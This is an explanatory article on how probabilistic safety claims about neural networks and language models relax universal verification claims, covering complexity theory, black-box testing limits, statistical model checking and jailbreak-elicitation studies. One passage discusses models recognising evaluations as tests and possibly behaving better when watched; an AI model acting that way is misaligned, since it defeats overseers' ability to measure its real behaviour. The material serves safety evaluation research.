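# Probabilistic relaxations of universal safety claims about AI models

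## What a universal safety claim says and how a probabilistic one weakens it

A universal safety claim about an AI model is the statement that the model behaves acceptably on every input in a given set. This form of claim comes from formal verification, the branch of computer science concerned with proving programs correct. A probabilistic safety claim is weaker because it allows failures, as long as they are rare among inputs drawn from a stated distribution. Since about 2018, researchers have developed several versions of the probabilistic claim for neural networks, first for image classifiers and later for language models.

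Both claims need a model, a set of inputs and a property that the model's behaviour should have. Suppose an image classifier, a network that labels pictures, correctly labels a picture of a handwritten digit as a 7. The input set could be all pictures that differ from this one by at most a small amount in each pixel, and the property could be that the label stays 7. A picture that someone has deliberately altered slightly to change its label is called an adversarial example. Zhao (2025) notes in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, a guide to the field, that people often cannot see the alteration.

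For a language model, the input set could be all prompts up to some length, and the property could be that the answer gives no usable help with a crime. One test request in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) asks how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their banking details. In practice, a second model trained to grade harmfulness usually classifies whether an answer counts as help, so any claim about the first model is relative to that grader. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) make this point in *BEAVER*, which describes a verification program for language models.

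### The two statements

Write X for the input set and φ(x) for "the property holds when the model receives x". The universal claim is then:

> For every x in X, φ(x) holds.

The probabilistic claim is:

> p ≤ ε, where p is the probability that φ(x) fails when x is a draw from D.

D is the distribution that inputs are drawn from. The failure probability p depends on both the model and D, and usually nobody knows it exactly. The tolerance ε is the largest failure probability that the claim allows, and somebody has to choose it.

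Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, give both a universal and a probabilistic version of robustness. The universal version requires that any two inputs within a fixed distance of each other get the same output. The probabilistic version requires that, when two inputs drawn from the distribution D are close together, there is a probability of at least 1 − ε that their outputs differ by no more than a constant k times the distance between the inputs. They expected most real networks to violate the universal version.

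A counterexample, meaning a single input on which the property fails, refutes the universal claim but not the probabilistic one, which already allows for some failures. In their position paper *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling*, Mangal, Nori and Orso observe that neither of the usual approaches to checking software therefore suits a probabilistic claim, because proving correctness on all inputs is more than the claim needs and finding one bad input is not enough to refute it.

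Suppose a toy model takes strings of 30 bits as input and behaves well on all but one of the 2³⁰ possible strings. The universal claim is false. But if D is uniform, then p is 2⁻³⁰, about one in a billion, so a probabilistic claim with ε set at one in a million is true. A tester who tried a million random strings would almost certainly find no failure.

For the same model, p changes with D. If people type the failing string half the time, p is one half. If the source of inputs never produces that string, p is zero, even though the universal claim is still false. A statement such as "this model fails less than once in a million" therefore has no meaning until someone specifies D.

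*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) treats p = 0 as the classical, universal notion of a verified network. On a finite input set, the two are equivalent if D gives every input a nonzero probability. The universal claim can also be recovered without relying on a single choice of D. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines a score as the probability of correct behaviour under the least favourable distribution in a family, and proves that this score equals worst-case robustness when the family includes every possible distribution.

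### Four sources of chance

The word "probability" in a safety evaluation can refer to at least four different things, and the numbers are not interchangeable.

The probability in the definition above is over the draw of the input. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) make their small language models always return the top-scoring next token (a word or piece of a word). This makes the models deterministic, so the only randomness is in the draw of the prompt. A typical claim is "At most one prompt in a million from D makes the model produce the forbidden word," where ε is one in a million.

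Deployed chatbots, however, usually pick each token at random according to probabilities that the network computes, so the same prompt can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) fixes the prompt and studies only this randomness in the answers. The safety claim then becomes "On this prompt, at most one answer in a million is harmful." *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the probability that a query gets a harmful answer its elicitation probability.

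A small probability of harm can still matter. Angell and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available model, 313 harmful requests. The model gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of them when it produced one deterministic answer per request, and at least one harmful reply to 74% when it produced 10,000 sampled answers per request. Some of the rise may come from the automatic grader, which also had 10,000 chances per request to make a mistake. The strict universal claim, that no possible answer to any prompt is harmful, therefore has almost no chance of holding for a model that samples its output. Nazeri and colleagues write that the probability of harm is rarely exactly zero even after careful safety training.

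When both the prompt and the answer are random, p is the average of the elicitation probabilities over D, so very different patterns of failure can give the same p. If p is one in a million, every prompt could fail once in a million tries, or one prompt in a million could fail every time. In the second case, someone who has found a bad prompt can make the model fail whenever they use it.

Noise added on purpose is a third source. Randomized smoothing, a defence for classifiers, classifies many copies of a picture, each with random noise added, and returns the most common label. "With this noise added, the network answers 7 in 99% of draws" describes the defender's own procedure, not how often users will meet a failure. Zhao groups smoothing with the worst-case methods because the noise is used to certify a distance within which no adversarial example exists, which is a universal claim.

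Finally, a test on a random sample of inputs may miss a model's failures by chance. The check's error probability, δ, is an upper limit on the chance that it approves a model it should reject. If ε is one in a million and δ is 1%, the developer can say, "If the model really failed more than once in a million draws, this test would have approved it with a chance of at most 1%." Running more tests can push δ towards zero without changing how often the model fails, so "99% confidence" does not mean that the model is safe 99% of the time.

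*Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) presents PROVERO, a tool whose user sets a threshold for p, which serves as ε, and chooses δ separately. The user also sets a small margin above the threshold. If p is below the threshold or above the margin, the tool gives the right verdict with probability at least 1 − δ. The tool may give either verdict if p is within the margin.

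PROVERO needs only black-box access (the model's outputs and nothing else). Other methods need white-box access to the weights and internal activity. For example, the method of Nazeri and colleagues uses the model's internal activity to steer its search towards harmful answers. The program of Wadhwa and colleagues needs the model's full list of next-token probabilities, so it can't be used on most models that outsiders can reach only through a company's interface.

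One result from Wadhwa and colleagues combines three sources of chance in a single claim. They asked five openly available models for private email addresses from the Enron corpus of company emails, using system prompts that urged the models to misbehave. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the prompts in their distribution are risky for every one of the five models, where a risky prompt is one that yields a leaked address with probability above 10%. The 10% refers to the model's sampling of its answer. The program adds up exact probabilities for each prompt, so this part of the bound is sound, meaning it is proved to hold with no sampling error. The 42% refers to the draw of the prompt. The 95% reflects that the team checked 300 prompts instead of the whole distribution, and it corresponds to a δ of 5%.

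### Three choices of D

For image classifiers, the usual D is random noise around a known picture. Webb and colleagues use uniform noise, in which every picture within a fixed distance of the original is equally likely. Uniform noise is easy to define and quick to sample, but cameras may not produce it, and the result could be very different under the noise they do produce. Wang and colleagues tested a standard network, ResNet18, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and let each pixel value change by at most 16 steps out of 255. They counted only pictures that the network classified correctly without noise.

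| How the altered pictures arise | Share still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 97.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 95.3% |
| Noise distribution learned so as to cause errors | 76.3% |
| Strongest attack tried | 0% |

All four rows use the same network and the same limit on the size of the change. A developer who reported only the first row could truthfully claim a failure probability under 3%. Wang and colleagues propose the learned distribution as a cautious choice when the real noise is unknown, which they think is usually the case.

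Language models have no obvious equivalent of uniform noise, but their developers have records of what people typed. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that takes past conversations, removes the old model's last reply and has a new model write its own. D is then recent use, which is close to what most people would want it to mean, but it does not cover all use. The full paper on the method, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, excludes business customers, programming-interface traffic, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and everyone who had not allowed use of their data. OpenAI also says the method cannot be expected to measure behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. And past use may stop resembling future use once a more capable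 model is available.

Machine-written prompts avoid that floor, since a model can produce as many as the tester's budget allows. Jones and colleagues used a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, trained to be helpful without the usual refusals, to write queries seeking instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 queries for each. This D concentrates on the prompts that worry the developer. A failure probability under it applies when every user asks about chlorine gas, for example, and is a poor guide to ordinary traffic. Jones and colleagues distinguish the evaluation distribution from the deployment distribution but assume in their forecasts that the two are equal.

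Another drawback of artificial prompts is that a model may recognise them as tests. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use, the model labelled real traffic as a test 5.4% of the time and conventional evaluations, most of them synthetic, almost 100% of the time. If a model behaves better when it believes it is being tested, p under the test distribution will be lower than p in real use.

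Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request in innocuous ways can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Two distributions that look alike to a human reader may therefore give quite different values of p.

### Why accept the weaker claim

In a 2019 position paper, Mangal and colleagues argued that outside hostile settings, where nobody chooses inputs to cause trouble, a failure on an image that will almost never occur may be acceptable. They added that, because learning algorithms are random processes that work from samples, it would be surprising if one produced a network that was right everywhere. This second argument is a good reason to expect universal claims to be false, but it doesn't show that the remaining failures are harmless.

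A universal claim is also hard to check. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are roughly 10⁹⁴ prompts of just 20 tokens, far too many to test. Exact methods that avoid testing every prompt are limited too, because verifying a neural network is NP-hard in general. Webb and colleagues concluded that full verification was neither achievable nor necessary for most applications, because engineers already accept some level of risk. Their example was a network that recognises objects in the path of a self-driving car. It will certainly make some mistakes, and the manufacturer needs to know how many. A universal claim can only be true or false, so a counterexample refutes it without showing how often the network fails.

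One objection to probabilistic claims is that safety is about the worst case. Jones and colleagues work with probabilities throughout, but they grant that for the gravest risks even one failure can be catastrophic. Wu and Hilton begin their paper with the same worry. Inputs that are very rare in training or testing can become common when circumstances change, especially when people write jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safety training). They present estimating small probabilities as a more modest goal on the way to preventing such failures.

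Baluta and colleagues consider the objection that only the nearest adversarial example matters for security, because an adversary will exploit the weakest point. They respond by comparing two classifiers. The first one's nearest error is far from the original image, but errors fill most of the surrounding region. The second has an error close by but few errors overall. Under randomized smoothing, the second classifier gives the right label and the first does not, so the share of bad inputs can matter even to a defender. They also found that their share-based measure correlated strongly with the distances at which prominent attacks succeeded. This is useful for comparing networks, but a correlation with known attacks doesn't guarantee that the measure will predict how new ones perform.

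Zhao proposes assigning worst-case robustness to security and probabilistic robustness to safety and reliability, where standards already set acceptable failure rates. This division suits a camera with sensor noise but is harder to maintain for a chatbot, which receives inputs from anyone with an account, including adversaries. In the 30-bit model, a person who learns the failing string can send it every time, so p is 1 for that person's inputs.

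## How much easier the weaker claim is to check

The effort needed to check a safety claim depends mostly on how accurately the check has to measure p. Allowing a few failures does not by itself make the claim easier to check. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems need, makes this precise.

The class NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate, which is evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. This means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. "Does this model have an unsafe input?" is in NP because anyone who receives an unsafe input can run the model on it and see the failure. The class coNP contains the questions for which every "no" has a short certificate. "Is this model safe on every input?" is in coNP because one unsafe input proves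 that the answer is no. No known kind of short certificate can prove that the answer is yes for every safe model.

A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for everything in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. The standard example is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that every clause, such as "A or B or not C", is true. Most computer scientists believe that 3-SAT has no polynomial-time method, or equivalently that P, the class of problems with such methods, differs from NP.

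### A logic formula as a neural network

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, showed how to turn any 3-SAT formula into a ReLU network. Such a network consists of weighted sums and units called ReLUs, which compute max(0, z): a negative number becomes zero and a positive one passes through unchanged. The network has one input for each variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and imitates the formula as follows:

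- "Not a" becomes 1 − a.
- "a or b or c" becomes 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − c). This is 0 if all three are 0, and 1 if at least one of them is 1.
- "And" becomes a sum of the clause outputs. With m clauses, the sum equals m only if every clause is true.

If an output of m counts as unsafe, the network has an unsafe input exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula, so a fast way to find unsafe inputs would also solve 3-SAT. The universal claim holds exactly when no assignment satisfies the formula, which makes checking it coNP-hard.

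This works only if the inputs are 0 or 1, and a real network also accepts fractions. If every input is ½, each clause adds up to 1½ and outputs 1, so the network reaches the unsafe total whatever the formula says. Katz and colleagues added a small circuit to each input that was supposed to force it close to 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found that this circuit lets through every value between 0 and 1. Their replacement computes

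> z = max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½,

which is the distance of x from ½, minus ½. It is zero only when x is 0 or 1, so adding the condition z = 0 for every input repairs the proof.

Sälzer and Lange also corrected the argument that the problem belongs to NP. The 2017 proof used the unsafe input as the certificate, but a real number can have endlessly many digits, and the proof did not show that a short unsafe input always exists. They instead use a list of which ReLUs are on and which are off as the certificate. Once that list is fixed, the network reduces to linear equations and inequalities, and linear programming can determine in polynomial time whether any input satisfies them. The difficulty comes from the number of possible lists, which doubles with each additional ReLU.

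The hardness result also holds for small or shallow networks. Sälzer and Lange proved NP-hardness for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) extends the coNP-hardness of verification with one hidden layer to any input set that contains a solid region, however small. The worst case therefore remains hard even when the claim covers only inputs very close to one picture.

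This hardness concerns the worst case, and particular networks can be much easier to check. Katz and colleagues applied their tool to 45 networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, each with 300 ReLUs and so 2³⁰⁰ possible on-off lists. For one property, the tool split the problem into roughly 1.5 million cases and finished on 41 networks in a total of about 110 hours, but ran out of time on the other four. Tools have improved a great deal since then, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) still describes networks with more than a few million neurons as a challenge.

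### How accurately the check must know p

Finding p exactly is at least as hard as checking the universal claim. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, count the unsafe inputs on a finite grid. Dividing the count by the number of grid points gives what they call the violation rate, which equals p when D is uniform. In one toy network with two inputs, 8,951 of 10,201 grid points were unsafe, a rate of 87.7%.

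They proved that this counting problem is #P-complete. The class #P contains the problems of counting the certificates for an NP question, such as counting the assignments that satisfy a formula. Each satisfying assignment matches exactly one unsafe input of the network that encodes the formula, so counting the unsafe inputs also counts the satisfying assignments. An exact count also shows whether there are any unsafe inputs, which settles the universal claim.

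Deciding whether p ≤ ε is about as hard as computing p exactly if the verdict must always be right. Suppose a program could correctly decide this for any ε, and we ran it on a model with 30-bit inputs and a uniform D. The number of failing inputs is between 0 and 2³⁰, and each run can halve the remaining range, so 31 runs are enough to find the exact count, and therefore p.

Continuous noise does not make p easier to compute in general. In the repaired encoding, the unsafe inputs consist entirely of exact zeros and ones. A uniform draw from the range between 0 and 1 hits such a point with probability zero, so p is zero even when the formula has a solution. But a slightly larger network can first round each input, turning anything below ¼ into 0 and anything above ¾ into 1. Each satisfying assignment then corresponds to a box of unsafe inputs with sides of length ¼. With n inputs, p equals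 the number of satisfying assignments divided by 4ⁿ, so computing it is as hard as before.

Estimating p to within a fixed additive error, by contrast, is easy. A tester draws inputs from D, runs the model on each and reports the share that fail. By a standard bound, about 26,500 draws put the estimate within one percentage point of p with 99% confidence. That number does not depend on the size of the network or the input set, which is why the probabilistic claim is so much easier to check. But an estimate of zero, give or take one point, is consistent with both a model that never fails and one that fails once in a thousand draws.

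For rare failures, a developer would rather know p to within a constant factor, say between half and twice its true value. Such an estimate must be zero when p is zero and positive when p is positive, no matter how small p is. Computing it would therefore let us decide whether a formula is satisfiable, so this kind of estimation is NP-hard in general.

But it is not much harder than that. In 1983 the computer scientist Larry Stockmeyer showed that a randomized method can approximate such counts with the help of an NP oracle, an imaginary device that answers any NP question in one step. One way is to pick a random subset of the input bits, toss a coin to choose even or odd, and keep only the inputs that have an even or odd number of ones in that subset, according to the toss. Each such rule removes about half of the remaining failing inputs. The oracle is then used to check whether any are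 left. If the failing inputs run out after about ten rules, there were roughly 2¹⁰, or a thousand, to begin with. Repeating the procedure makes a badly wrong estimate unlikely.

A practical method by Marzari and colleagues has a similar structure but uses an ordinary yes-or-no verification tool instead of the oracle. Their program, CountingProVe, repeatedly splits the input region at a point chosen to divide the known failures evenly, and keeps one side at random. When the region is small enough, the program counts the violations in it exactly and scales the count back up. It returns a lower limit on the violation rate that holds with a stated confidence. This can refute the claim p ≤ ε but can't support it, which would take an upper limit.

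### The limit on black-box testing

All these hardness results apply to someone who has the network's weights. A tester with black-box access faces another limit, which follows from a short counting argument.

Let ε be one in a million, and divide the inputs into 999,999 blocks that are equally likely under D. Each block has a probability slightly above ε, so a model that fails throughout one block violates the claim. Suppose a builder picks a block at random and makes a model that fails on exactly that block. The tester must reject this model but approve a perfect one. Until a query lands in the bad block, both models give the same answers, so earlier answers don't help the tester choose the next query. With q queries the tester reaches at most q blocks, so the chance of hitting the bad one is at most q/999,999. Catching the faulty model with 99% probability (δ = 1%) therefore takes about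 990,000 queries.

The same argument gives a minimum on the order of 1/ε for any small ε, and simple random testing comes close to it. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2026), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, accept a region of inputs once the network has behaved correctly on all of ln δ / ln(1 − ε) random samples from it. For the figures above, that is about 4.6 million samples, less than five times the minimum. They settle for a probabilistic answer because the exact problem is #P-hard.

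Whether a million queries saves much work depends on ε. If one failure in a million is tolerable, a language model with 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token prompts needs no more queries than a small classifier. But for the 30-bit model with a single failing string, a claim that excludes this failure needs an ε below 2⁻³⁰. The tester then has to try nearly all of the billion or so strings, which is almost the same as checking the universal claim exhaustively. In general, if ε shrinks exponentially as inputs get longer, the number of queries grows exponentially and the saving disappears. With white-box access, tools such as the one in *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) can avoid this limit for some networks by deriving bounds on p from the weights.

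Property testing, a field of computer science that studies how to judge a large object after reading only a small part of it, relaxes its question in a similar way. A property tester must accept any object that has the property and reject any that differs from every such object in more than a fraction ε of places. It may give either verdict on anything in between, much as PROVERO may when p falls within its margin. For safety, the object would be a table that lists "pass" or "fail" for every input, and the property would be that every entry is a pass. If the tester accepts the table, we can conclude with high confidence that at most a fraction ε of the entries are fails.

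For some properties, a function that is right on most inputs can be used to find the right answer on any input with high probability. Suppose a function f on bit strings agrees with a linear function g on all but a share ε of inputs, where linear means that g(x + y) = g(x) + g(y). We can find g(x) for any x by picking a random string r and computing f(x + r) − f(r). Since x + r and r are each uniformly random, f is right on both with probability at least 1 − 2ε, even if an adversary chose x.

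The trick works because a linear function's value on one input can be computed from its values on others. Safety has no comparable rule, because a harmless reply to one prompt does not determine what the reply to another should be. A user of a nearly safe model therefore cannot correct a bad answer by combining good ones.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

If P differs from NP, NP-hardness rules out a polynomial-time method, but it does not establish how slow the best method must be. For more exact bounds, researchers long relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that for some constant c > 0, every method for 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case.

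The hypothesis is false. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a method, found by an internal Claude model in October 2026, whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n. The method also counts the satisfying assignments. OpenAI announced its own refutation that month, and Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reports that a simpler one followed in November.

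One affected result concerns verifying neural networks. For a network with d inputs and one hidden layer of n ReLUs, a simple method examines every region of inputs on which the network is linear, which takes roughly n^d steps. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, proved that this is essentially the best possible if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds. That conclusion has now lost its support. They also proved, without the hypothesis, that the problem is NP-hard and W[1]-hard. W[1]-hardness is still evidence that the exponent of n must grow with d, but not that it must grow in proportion to d.

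The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow points out in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that a lower bound may still be true after losing its support. The new method also doesn't speed up every problem in NP. Using it on another problem requires first translating that problem into 3-SAT, and Fortnow explains that for some problems the translation adds so many variables that there is no speedup. The encoding by Katz and colleagues doesn't help, because it turns formulas into networks and a verifier would need to turn networks into formulas.

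OpenAI's algorithm has no practical effect for now. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that it amounts to exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

Finding an unsafe input is NP-complete whether or not P equals NP, which remains an open question. If P equals NP, universal claims about ReLU networks can be checked in polynomial time, and Stockmeyer's method makes it feasible to estimate p to within a constant factor. A black-box tester would still need on the order of 1/ε queries, because that bound holds however fast the tester can compute.

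## Random testing and statistical model checking

The simplest way to come close to the black-box minimum is plain random testing. The tester runs the model on n independent draws from D and has a judge (a person or a program) mark every result as a pass or a failure. Suppose the model passes every time. If its failure probability were above ε, the chance of this happening would be less than

> (1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ e^(−εn).

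Setting e^(−εn) equal to δ gives n = ln(1/δ)/ε. So n tests without a failure support the claim p ≤ ln(1/δ)/n with confidence 1 − δ. At 95% confidence, δ = 1/20 and ln 20 ≈ 3, so the bound is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

Three hundred clean tests therefore support a failure probability of at most 1%, and 3,000 support 0.1%. An ε of one in a million requires about 3 million clean tests, which would take a single machine five weeks at one second per test. The bound can't be made much tighter without other evidence, because a model with p equal to 3/n passes all n tests about 5% of the time.

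### Allowing for some failures

A single failure in 3 million tests does not prove that p is above one in a million. A model that fails once in ten million draws has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3 million tests, so a tester who allows no failures will often reject models that easily meet the claim. The tester can instead decide in advance how many failures to allow, and run more tests.

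In 1934 the statisticians Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published an exact rule for this. After k failures in n tests, their upper limit on p is the value at which k or fewer failures would have probability δ. Any larger p would make so good a result even less likely. With no failures, the rule reduces to the zero-failure bound. For an ε of one in a million and 95% confidence, it gives these numbers:

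| Failures allowed | Tests needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6.3 million |
| 5 | 10.5 million |
| 10 | 17.0 million |

A tester who also wants a lower limit splits δ equally between the two ends. Ten failures in 1,000 tests then give a 95% interval from 0.5% to 1.8%. With no failures, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit is about 3.7/n instead of 3/n.

Nazeri and colleagues computed such intervals, at 99% confidence, for one prompt at two temperatures. Temperature controls how often a language model picks less likely tokens. At 0.7 they saw no harmful answers, so the lower limit stayed at zero however many they sampled. At 1.0 they saw four harmful answers, and the limits jumped abruptly instead of narrowing steadily. Random sampling can thus give a useful upper limit on the probability of a rare harm long before it gives a useful lower limit.

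Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler formula for estimating p to within a fixed error, whatever p is:

> n = ln(2/δ) / (2 × error²)

For an error of 0.01 and a δ of 0.05, this comes to about 18,400 tests. A Clopper–Pearson interval reaches the same precision with fewer than 10,000, even when p is one half, the hardest case. The formula is impractical for rare failures, since an error of one in a million would take 1.8 trillion tests. The number of tests grows with the inverse square of the error.

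Some popular shortcuts err in the other direction. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) surveys software that estimates probabilities by simulation and finds that many programs use intervals based on the normal curve. These intervals miss the true value more often than their stated confidence allows. The textbook version is worst when a model passes every test. The interval then has zero width, so even ten tests without a failure would put p at exactly zero.

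### Stopping early

Fixing the number of tests in advance is wasteful if the answer is obvious after the first hundred, but a tester who stops whenever the results look good loses the guarantee. Suppose a model fails slightly more than once in a million draws, and its developer responds to each failed test by repeating it with 3 million new inputs. The model has nearly a 5% chance of passing each attempt, and about a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten. Budde and colleagues describe a subtler version of this error, in which the tester recomputes a Clopper–Pearson interval after every test and stops once it is narrow enough. Because the interval's width depends on the share of failures seen so far, the stopping point depends on the estimate, and the interval misses the true failure rate more often than its confidence level allows.

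In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald found a way to stop early without losing the guarantee. His sequential test compares two failure probabilities, one that the tester would be happy to approve and one that the tester wants to reject. Take 0.1% as the good rate and 1% as the bad rate, with at most a 5% chance of error in either case. The test then runs as follows:

1. Start with a score of 1. The score measures how many times more likely the results so far are under the bad rate than under the good one.
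2. After a failure, multiply the score by 10, because a failure is ten times as likely under the bad rate.
3. After a pass, multiply it by 0.99/0.999, or about 0.991.
4. Reject the model if the score reaches 20. Approve it if the score falls to 1/20. Otherwise, draw another input.

A model that never fails is approved after about 330 draws. Each failure cancels about 254 passes, and two failures within about the first 180 draws lead to rejection. On average the test takes roughly 420 draws if p is 0.1% and 250 if p is 1%, while a fixed-size test with the same error limits needs about 630. A score of 20 means the results are 20 times as likely under the bad rate as under the good one, so such results can occur at most one time in 20 under the good rate. This limits wrongful rejections, and the same reasoning with the rates swapped limits wrongful approvals.

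Most of the tests saved by stopping early are saved on models that are clearly bad. If a failure rate of one in a million counts as bad and one in ten million counts as good, approving a model still takes at least 3.3 million tests, because no stopping rule can require fewer tests than the black-box minimum.

PROVERO, a tool by Baluta and colleagues, uses a similar idea to decide whether fewer than a share θ of inputs fail. This is hardest when p is close to θ, so the tool starts with easier tests. Suppose θ is 10%, the margin is 0.1 percentage points and the true p is 30%. The tool first tests whether p is below 3% or above 6%. The samples do not support a value below 3%, so it then tests whether p is below 15% or above 25%. The samples support a value above 25%, so the tool answers "no". If neither test had given an answer, the tool would have moved both ranges closer to θ and tried again.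 It divides δ among all the tests it might run, so the chance of any mistake stays below δ.

In this example, PROVERO needs 4,246 samples for 99% confidence. Estimating p to the same precision would take 55 million samples. Baluta and colleagues estimate that running that many through one large network would take more than 1,083 hours on a graphics processor.

They ran the tool on 38 image classifiers. Thirty-three recognise handwritten digits and have between about 3,000 and 90,000 hidden units, the computing elements between a network's input and its output. The other five classify photographs and have 15 to 50 million hidden units. The tool took an average of 30 seconds per image on the digit networks. On VGG16, one of the photograph networks, it needed about 658,000 samples per image at 0.003 seconds each, or roughly half an hour. It failed to reach a verdict in fewer than 5% of cases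 for the digit networks and fewer than 2% for the photograph networks. ERAN, a leading tool for proving the universal claim, ran out of time on all five photograph networks.

However, the two tools check different properties, since PROVERO can return "yes" for a network that sometimes fails. In one series of its tests, θ was 0.01% and the margin was 0.1 percentage points, so a network that fails on 0.1% of inputs could get a "yes". Such a verdict therefore supports a failure probability of at most 0.11%, rather than 0.01%.

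### Testing whole runs

The tests described so far check the model's output on one input at a time. A system that acts over many steps needs a different test because small error rates accumulate. A controller that is right 99.9% of the time at each step has a 37% chance of making no mistake in 1,000 independent steps. Chakraborty, Raskin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS* that a controller's rare mistakes may also come at the worst moments, so they evaluate trained networks on whole simulated games as well as on single decisions.

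Statistical model checking extends random testing to such systems. Ordinary model checking explores every state that a system can reach, which becomes impossible when there are too many. *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* (D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) describes the statistical version as needing only a system that a computer can simulate. The tester simulates many runs and checks each one against a temporal property, a statement about how events unfold over time, such as "the vehicle does not crash before it reaches the goal". Each run either satisfies or violates the property, so it serves as an ordinary pass-or-fail test.

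Håkan Younes and Reid Simmons introduced statistical model checking in 2002, using Wald's sequential test to decide whether the probability of satisfying a property exceeds a threshold. In 2004, Thomas Hérault and colleagues estimated the probability itself, calculating the sample size in advance from a Hoeffding-type bound. In both approaches, the number of runs depends on the required precision and confidence, not on the system's number of states.

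The property should have a time limit, because the tester has to stop at some point and a run that has not crashed after 10,000 steps may still crash later. Without a limit, a guarantee requires extra knowledge about the system and can take an extremely long time to obtain. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) mentions an earlier algorithm that would have to simulate a system with only 12 states for longer than the age of the universe.

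*Deep Statistical Model Checking* (Gros, Hermanns and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to neural networks that make decisions. It describes the task as a Markov decision process, a model in which an agent chooses an action in each state and chance then determines the next state. The process has no definite failure probability until the agent's choices are fixed. Using a trained network to make every choice fixes them and leaves only chance, so the tester can simulate runs. The network can stay a black box because the simulator needs only the actions it chooses.

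Their test case was Racetrack, a game in which a vehicle must cross a grid to a goal line without hitting a wall. At each step the network can change the vehicle's speed by one unit in each direction, but the change fails 20% of the time because the road is slippery. The team estimated the probability of a crash from every cell of the map, to within one percentage point at 95% confidence. On the smallest of three maps, the probability was mostly below 10%. On the other two, it was above 50% across large areas, even with the best networks that training had produced.

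The maps of results also revealed faults that the usual measure of training progress had not shown. Between 70,000 and 90,000 practice games, one network's average score rose slightly, but its chance of reaching the goal fell below 25% in one area near the start. Another network, which always began its practice games at the starting line, had learned only one of the two routes around a ring-shaped track and was useless on the other. In a later study, the group enlarged the game to almost 150 million states, and the number of runs needed per cell barely changed.

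The 95% confidence applies to each cell separately. One map measures 30 by 33 cells, so dozens of its estimates could be off by more than one point. D'Argenio and colleagues address the same problem in their own work by dividing δ among all the intervals. With Hoeffding's formula, 95% confidence that all 990 estimates are within one point only requires increasing the runs per cell from 18,400 to about 53,000.

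A greater obstacle is the need for a simulator. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies*, note that the method requires a formal model of the task that a computer can run. Racetrack has one because it is a game with written rules. For real traffic, any error in the model of the road and the other drivers would carry over into the estimate.

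### Certificates for language models

Applying these intervals to a language model requires a D from which a program can draw prompts. LLMCert-B, which Isha Chaudhary and colleagues introduced in 2024, defines such distributions to test for bias. Each draw is a set of prompts that differ only in the demographic group they mention, with a random prefix. The prefix can be a string of random tokens, a mixture of known jailbreaks or a slightly altered jailbreak. A judge decides whether the model treated the groups differently, and the certificate is a Clopper–Pearson interval computed from the results.

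A certificate of this kind requires few samples but gives only a loose bound. After 50 draws without a biased response, the 95% two-sided interval still allows bias in up to 7% of draws. A sample of this size can reveal a model that fails often, but the interval is far too wide to support a claim about rare failures.

In 2025 Chengxiao Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues extended the approach to conversations with several turns. Their framework, C3LLM, links questions of similar meaning in a network and samples a conversation by moving at random from one question to the next. For the worst model they tested, the lower limit on the probability of a catastrophic answer reached 70%. That figure depends on a D designed to draw out failures, so it does not estimate the probability for ordinary users.

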